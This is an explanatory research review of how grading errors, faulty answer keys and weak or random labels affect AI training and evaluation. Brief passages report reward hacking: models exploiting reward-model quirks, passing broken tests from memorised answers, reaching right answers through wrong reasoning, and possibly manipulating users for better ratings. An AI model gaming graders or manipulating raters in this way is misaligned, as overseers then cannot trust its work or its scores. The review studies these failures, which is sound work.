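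Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement between graders with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The experts scored 0.76 against each other. With ordinary prompting, no AI model reached 0.70 even when given the official solution and the marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. When given both and marking each solution once, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B still gave 1.4 to 2.2 points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

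We would expect over-scoring if professional-looking proofs mislead graders. But Ospanov and colleagues had no badly written versions of the same flawed proofs, so they can't separate the effect of polish from the difficulty of finding the errors. Neither study tested whether polish misleads human experts. The evidence on that comes from people judging prose, few of whom were experts.

Better grading can improve results without any change in the model. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then had different graders choose the best proof for each problem. The proofs chosen by an AI grader that only marked them right or wrong averaged 2.48 points out of 7. When the AI grader had the official solution and marking scheme, and used the median of five markings, its choices averaged 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. So o3 was writing much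 better proofs than the right-or-wrong grader could pick out, and in training, that grader would have rewarded weaker proofs.

### Faults in tests and answer keys

Experts also make mistakes when they prepare tests and answer keys, and several audits in 2026 revealed how often.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports. A model gets the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers later re-examined each of the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts.

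The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). That is about 16% of the whole set, even if the other 362 tasks have no faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a working repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required something that the task description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests checked whether three had been repaired.

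A model can pass such tests if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Its reasoning on one task included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

This recommendation didn't last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the set, while AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken. Leading models had by then passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the set.

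Some of those passes may be due to tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the AI agents named it in 4.1%. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such tests, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 often failed, and lax tests are easy to pass.

Answer keys in advanced mathematics have had similar flaws. FrontierMath is a set of problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When Epoch released a corrected version in June, the share had grown to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed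 errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the corrections but their ranking changed little. This suggests that the old version had marked many correct answers as wrong.

These test sets measure models, and developers' private training tasks may be better or worse. The damage in training would depend on the kind of fault. A test that demands a function name nobody could guess only wastes computing power. Tests that check too little do more harm because they reward unfinished work, as the two simplest tests did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. A wrong answer key is most harmful when a natural mistake leads to the same answer, because training then reinforces the mistake.

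Finding the faults took at least 828 expert reviews for the first audit and 1,430 for the second. In all three cases, AI helped choose what people should check, which made the work manageable. The totals therefore leave out any fault that neither the software nor a model's failures pointed to.

### Results that few people can check

Research problems often have no official solution, and only a few specialists may be able to follow a proof. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes experts' time as the bottleneck for such work. It cites mathematicians who proved new results with AI in late 2025. Two of them estimated that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect, and another had to spend days filling in details that GPT-5 had left out.

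Son and colleagues paid problem writers about $600 for each problem, including a written solution and easier variants, and had people check 630 AI solutions by reading the reasoning as well as comparing the answers. One problem in their collection shows why a non-specialist can't help much. The answer is a number connected with a certain algebraic structure. In one wrong solution, an AI correctly worked out that this was the number of objects of one kind, but then confused them with objects of another kind and gave 170 instead of 11,504. Only someone who knows both kinds of object would notice the error.

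One way to grade a solution without knowing the answer is to show it to a model and measure whether it helps the model solve related problems whose answers are known. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B judged solutions directly, the one it ranked highest was correct 67% of the time. The indirect method raised this to 76%. It saves experts from reading every solution, but an expert still has to write the related problems and solve them.

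OpenAI had the same difficulty with ten research problems it attempted from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. Demand for this review is probably rising. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

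A program can do part of the checking when people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a formal language precise enough for every step to be checked automatically. Until recently, Lean was of limited use with language models. Dekoninck and colleagues found that, on a sample of university competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83%, while the best model they compared it with in Lean solved fewer than 19%. Ma and colleagues studied prose proofs partly because automatic translation into Lean was still unreliable.

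In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Each problem had been open for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026), and the accompanying manuscript runs to 249 pages. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and Quartz reports that the word doesn't appear in these files.

Such a file settles whether the formal statement follows from its definitions and the axioms. Nobody has to read the argument to be sure of that, so its length and polish don't matter. But the file doesn't show whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. If someone uses natural numbers to state that the difference between two quantities is zero, the theorem may hold only because the second quantity is larger. Lean would accept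 the proof, and a person would have to notice that it proves the wrong thing.

People still have to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it takes somebody who knows the subject. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the AI produced the mathematical arguments, while people at the company helped prepare the manuscripts and write the Lean versions. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that outside experts still need to confirm that the translation is faithful. They also have to decide whether the result is new and whether it matters, because Lean can't check either.

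## Training experiments that change only the labels

Researchers need training experiments to find out how much graders' mistakes harm a model that learns from the labels, because counting the mistakes doesn't show this. They train a model on the same tasks several times and change only the labels: what they describe, how many there are, how hard the labelled problems are, or who supplies them. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Their scores are out of date, but the differences between kinds of label may still hold.

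### Outcome labels and step labels

An outcome label marks only the final result, while step labels mark each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with whole-number answers. One version of a 70-billion-parameter model learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which gave it guidance on every step. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer.

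The researchers counted wrong final answers separately from right answers whose reasoning contained a mistake.

| What the model learned from | What picked the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with right answers | reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
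| People's worked solutions | reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's worked solutions | reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions that a reward model trained on outcomes scored highest | the same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

A final answer takes one to four tokens, while a worked solution takes hundreds. Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on worked solutions, but the reasoning behind them was faulty much more often. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the task is to find how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two and got the right answer.

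The fourth and fifth rows differ mainly in the labels used to train the reward model, and their results are nearly the same. The reward model trained on outcomes had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a bad step rarely leads to a right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get better ratings by manipulating its users.

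The figures for faulty reasoning are also noisy. For the model in the first row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the right answers, and at least one did in 31.7%. The gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore too small to interpret.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4 and many more labels. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems. They had each problem's final answer but no worked solution, and for nearly all the solutions they stopped at the first wrong step.

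The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Replacing one of them with a doubtful step at 30% lowers the score to 25%. Length also lowers the score, since 30 steps at 98% give only 55%.

To test the reward models, the researchers had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, then had each model choose one. The reward model trained on steps chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%, respectively.

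In this test, the two reward models had learned from different solutions as well as different labels. The researchers therefore ran a smaller version in which the large step-trained reward model replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions in different ways. Reward models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200. Outcome labels from the large reward model also gave better results than outcome labels from an answer key, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

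Step labels should help most on hard problems, where marking a whole solution "wrong" gives almost no information. Identifying which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake gives 3.3 bits.

Lightman and colleagues think their result differs from the 2022 one mostly because of scale. Uesato's team had 1,560 solutions with step labels, and in that smaller experiment a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. Step labels did better only when there were similar numbers of each.

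The choice of solutions to label also mattered. Most of the solutions that people labelled had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so the model must have misjudged at least one step. In the smaller experiment, each label on a solution chosen this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. If the same ratio held for the human labels, the 800,000 were as useful as about two million labels on randomly chosen solutions.

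### Automatic step labels and the return to outcomes

Step labels are expensive because a person has to follow the argument. Two 2024 projects, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, automated the work, according to *PRO-Step* (2026). The usual method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed from the end of step three but only one of eight succeeds from the end of step four, step four probably contains a mistake. At eight attempts per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 attempts and no human labelling.

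These labels can mark a wrong step as correct if the model fixes the mistake as it finishes the solution, or a sound step as wrong if the model fails to complete a difficult approach. The method turns outcome labels into step labels, so it needs an answer key and doesn't help where nobody knows the outcome. *BioPRM* (2026) cites work that goes further by deriving step scores directly from a model trained on outcome labels, which fits what Uesato's team noticed in 2022.

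Many developers have since returned to rewarding outcomes, as DeepSeek did for its 2025 reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One reason is that a step-level reward model's scores are only estimates learned from data. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against such a reward model can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that these reward models bring back the opportunities for cheating that answer checking had removed. It proposes that a program check each step instead, for example by testing whether an operation returns the right type of data.

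According to a 2024 study cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general models prompted to criticise each step.

None of this contradicts the 78.2% result, because Lightman's team used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and never trained GPT-4 against it. A grader can be good enough for choosing solutions and still fail once a model has been trained for many rounds to score well on it.

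### Optimising against a fixed stock of comparisons

Measuring how a reward model fails when answers are optimised against it takes more labels than researchers can afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these comparisons and optimised answers against the smaller models, while tracking the scores the InstructGPT model gave those answers.

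They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Both move the answers away from what the model would originally have written. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the fine that RLHF imposes. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score follows

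best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a reflects how fast the answers improve at first, and b reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = a/(2b), returns to its starting value at d = a/b, and then drops below it. The table shows this pattern for a = 1 and two illustrative values of b.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score, b = 0.2 | True score, b = 0.1 |
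|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 2.04 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

The answer with the highest score out of ten is probably one of the best, but the highest out of a million is more likely to be one that the reward model badly overrates. For example, longer answers may have been better in every comparison in the reward model's training data, so it keeps rewarding length even when that no longer makes answers better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

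More comparisons raised the true score and reduced the damage from heavy optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times didn't help at all, so extra computing couldn't replace the missing labels. The threshold is not very high, since 2,000 comparisons would cost about $55,000 if an expert earning $111 an hour spent 15 minutes on each.

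The timing of the comparisons also matters. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of drift into k stages, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model at each, would add b·d·ln k to the true score in reinforcement learning. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes the constants stay the same from stage to stage. But it is consistent with a 2017 experiment, in which the program that learned Pong did badly if all its comparisons came from the start of training.

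The problem persists without a reward model. Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve used for reinforcement learning describes these methods well, with quality judged by GPT-4's preferences.

Gao's team found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that the improvement over the starting model can't exceed

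σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If there are few comparisons, optimising harder is useless, and if the model may drift only a little, extra comparisons are.

The square root of a logarithm appears because the developer is picking the best of many candidates. The best of 10 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For 100 draws the figure is 2.5, and for 1,000 it is 3.2. Comparisons let a developer find the best among more candidates, but each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

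To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak true score rose almost exactly as the formula predicts, and the fit was only slightly looser when they made the judge's choices random enough to reverse a third of the labels. The score rises so slowly that, if the trend continued, repeating the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. At the expert's rate above, 300,000 comparisons would cost $8.3 million and 1.2 billion would cost $33 billion.

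That extrapolation is uncertain. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted about as well, and it predicts the next equal improvement at 150 million comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also chose their comparisons in advance, without using early results to decide what to label next, and selected among finished answers without training a model. They haven't tried the formula on human preferences. Still, both formulas imply that once a developer has a few hundred thousand comparisons, buying more of the same kind is a poor way to improve the model. Labelling the current model's most deceptive outputs should help more.

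### Easy problems in place of hard ones

If experts are expensive or often wrong on hard problems, a developer might train on easy ones and hope that the model generalises. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with Llama 2 70B and other open models on questions ranging from third-grade science to university mathematics and science. They either put about ten solved examples in the prompt or trained on 160, and always tested on hard questions. Their measure is

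supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is the score on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples or none. If the model scores 50% without examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy ones recover 8/10, or 80%, of the gap.

Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The result held for several definitions of difficulty, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. For university questions, school-level examples from the same subjects recovered nearly all of it, in models with both 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. In one comparison, eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade questions recovered 57%.

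When the researchers assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions, more often than not, than training on hard questions with the same budget. They also added mistakes to the labels, at twice the rate on hard questions. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, easy questions were the better choice.

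These results support the view that a little training mostly draws out what a model already knows. Ten third-grade questions are unlikely to teach university physics, and Hase and colleagues don't claim that the examples taught new skills. A model can also have a high recovery rate and still make many mistakes, as in the worked example, where it gets 42% of the hard questions wrong. The recovery rate can't show whether a much larger set of hard labels would have taught the model more. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions before.

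Another approach is to train a grader on easy problems and use it to mark attempts at hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) describes using such a grader either to choose among a model's attempts or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The approach assumes that checking a solution is easier than producing one, so the grader should generalize to harder problems better than the problem-solver does. The later reports that step-level reward models fail on harder mathematics count against it, although Lightman's exam results show that such a grader can still work after a modest change of subject.

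### A weak model's labels for a strong model

Hase's labels were easy but correct, whereas *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied labels that are often wrong because the labeller can't judge the answers. The OpenAI team trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The small model stood in for a human supervising a more knowledgeable AI.

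The large model could learn either to answer correctly or to copy its supervisor. The researchers measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model after training on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model after training on correct ones. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has gained 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0%.

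Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task:

- On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, the PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student it was about 25%, and it rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels.
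- On chess puzzles, it was close to zero for the weakest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were close in size. Going through models of intermediate size, each labelling for the next, helped.
- On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations added 10 to 20 points.

The last task is what reward models do in RLHF, so it matters most in judging whether human judgement limits training. Burns and colleagues list the difference between its results and those on the language questions as unexplained. A possible reason is that a base model has learned facts and grammar from its training text, but not the particular standard that OpenAI's labellers applied. If so, preferences are among the things that developers have to get from people.

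PGR can make weak labels look more useful than they are. Hase and colleagues point out that a strong model may already do much better than a weak supervisor without any labels. Suppose the large model in the example would have scored 80% with a well-worded question alone. Training on weak labels would then have lowered its score to 75%, but the PGR would still be 50%.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had trained on all the labels once, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak required correct answers. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest achieved only about a third of that gain. Even a small set of trustworthy labels could therefore help in deciding when to stop.

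*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from theory, with supporting experiments. Even a stronger student is limited mainly by its supervisor and by the objective it trains on. The supervisor has to be reasonably accurate, its confidence has to match how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

### Stand-ins for judges

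All of these experiments needed a source of truth to score the results. Hase's university questions had answer keys, OpenAI already had better answers than Burns's supervisors gave, and Gao's and Aouad's teams treated a large reward model's scores as the truth. The experiments only simulate the situation in which nobody can judge the work, and the simulated judges differ from people in ways that affect the results.

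A reward model that serves as the truth can't be fooled, by definition. Gao and colleagues note that their curves leave out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want, as when the robot hand in 2017 only appeared to grasp the ball. Real over-optimisation includes both this gap and the trained reward model's errors in predicting the labels. Aouad's team reversed labels at random, which doesn't reproduce a bias that all the judges share.

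Burns's small models made systematic mistakes, but these were perhaps unusually harmless. Larger students copied their supervisor's errors less, apparently because those errors were hard to imitate. Human errors may be much easier for a language model to imitate, since it learned from human writing. The researchers' tests with artificial mistakes suggest that students generalise less well when the mistakes are easy to copy. The researchers therefore expect their experiments to overestimate how well humans can supervise more capable models.

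They have a similar worry that the students already knew many of the answers, because text from the internet probably contains many of the test questions in some form, along with people's answers. The weak labels may then have only had to bring out that knowledge. An ability beyond any human's wouldn't appear in such text. In an experiment with images, a strong model that had learned beforehand only from unlabelled pictures still did significantly better than the weak model that supervised it, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers.

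A more realistic test would keep the known answers but use people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders label data for the strongest available models and checking whether the results resemble those from small models' labels.

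## Comparisons of models before and after feedback training

A model can learn from weak or easy labels if it already knows most of what they are meant to teach. Researchers can test this more directly by comparing a model before and after feedback training to see what the training brings out, adds and removes.

### Sudden jumps in ability

Such comparisons need a rule for deciding when a model has an ability. Researchers have argued about what that rule should be since Jason Wei and his colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some arithmetic tests, for example, models below a certain size scored near chance, and larger ones did much better.

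Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. If three models of increasing size get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, independently, they get 3%, 17% and 59% of the answers right, so their scores rise much more suddenly than their accuracy on each digit.

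The jump still matters to a developer whose grader checks only the final result, because the smallest model would earn almost no reward even though it has learned a good deal about arithmetic. People also use "emergent" for an ability or trait that appears, suddenly or not, without anyone having trained for it directly.

### Pass@k and the lowest useful success rate

A model that usually fails may still succeed now and then. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently, then

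pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a whole test, pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Most of the experiments below use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, it scores +7.9 and each failure scores −0.13, so the update strongly reinforces the successful attempt. If all 64 fail, every score is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. At a 2% success rate, nearly three in four groups of 64 contain at least one success.

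This fits the minimum success rate that interviewees gave Barber and Denain, which was either about 2–3% or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee would also include some tasks that the model never solves, because they can become learnable after it trains on easier ones. The same interviewee would drop tasks once the success rate reaches about 70%.

The minimum success rate depends on how many attempts a developer can afford. At 0.1%, it takes about 690 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. Mechanize's figures for August 2025 work out to $1.50 an attempt, so 690 attempts would cost about $1,000, which is as much as many of the tasks cost.

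However, a model's success rate before feedback training doesn't fully predict what that training can achieve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the open model OLMo, saved at different points in its training, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. Both were then given the same reinforcement learning with correct rewards. In their best runs, one version reached 8.5% and the other 55%. The second had presumably already learned things that didn't yet show in its answers.

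### Long reasoning from checked answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model gaining an ability without human labels on its reasoning steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues trained it from the base model DeepSeek-V3 Base without any demonstrations (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for writing out its reasoning before the answer. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers.

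The model's answers grew much longer during training. It began to check its work and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Nobody had rewarded any of these habits directly. Guo and colleagues conclude that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power matter more for reasoning than large-scale human annotation. People still had to write the questions and answer keys.

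Checking answers taught R1-Zero much less about what readers want than about how to solve problems. It mixed English and Chinese, and its text was hard to read. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers collected thousands of demonstrations of reasoning in a conversational style and later added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first demonstrations | Released R1 |
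|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Wins in an AI judge's comparisons (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |

The demonstrations improved instruction following, but mathematics scores fell sharply, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of demonstrations. Later reinforcement learning fully restored the AIME score but only partly restored the CNMO score.

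Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated how much a model's choices have to change to produce such gains. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The researchers had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These replacements made up about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

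The base model could carry out most of the reasoning, which makes this look like elicitation, but it didn't reliably make the choices that kept the reasoning on course. It wrote 96% of the tokens, but the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% amounted to roughly 250 choices in each. The researchers found no simple rule that could replace those choices. Inserting words such as "Wait" at fixed points didn't work, and accuracy reached only 14.7% when they used the token the base model rated most likely at each point of disagreement.

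### One example, or random rewards

A developer may need very few labels to bring out an ability the model already has. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, 500 problems from the MATH set, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems.

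One of the problems that worked well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except, at times, the final cube root. The dataset's answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Wang and colleagues also tried other labels for this problem.

| Label for the single problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the dataset's answer | 74.8% |
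| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

About 70% of the improvement required no label. Some of it came from learning to present answers in the expected format, and Wang and colleagues found the same for training on the full set. Using a plausible wrong answer as the label did more harm than using an absurd one, probably because the model sometimes gave the plausible answer and was rewarded for it.

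Although the sail problem needed only one label, the model attempted it more than a million times, with 1,024 attempts per training step. The effect was smaller on other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% when trained on the same problem, but only to 43.2% when trained on all 1,209 problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on one example worked only where the model was already well suited to the kind of task. In those cases, the benefit can extend to very different subjects. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one mathematics problem improved reasoning in subjects far from mathematics.

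Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any correct labels. When they rewarded its answers at random, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's limit on the size of each update tends to strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen already reasoned by writing code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. This rose to over 90% after training, and the habit happened to help.

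Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these, but random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found that wrong rewards helped a later model, Qwen3-8B, but not Llama or OLMo.

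The base model's starting score can also be misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the score back to its level without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

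Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues later obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, using OLMo 2. The effect depended on how far the model's earlier training had gone:

- After 34 billion tokens of text, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with average gains of about half a point.
- At the end of the main text-prediction stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3.
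- After 5 billion more tokens from a selected mixture with more task-focused material, random rewards added 26.8 points on average to a starting score of 13.5%.

The eight runs behind the last average varied widely. Four scored between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four did much worse. Across the 12 versions tested from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. This variation helps explain why different teams disagree. A developer would also need an answer key to tell a lucky run from an unlucky one, so random rewards don't remove the need for correct labels.

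In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised the accuracy of one version of the model from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the gains must have come from what the model had learned earlier.

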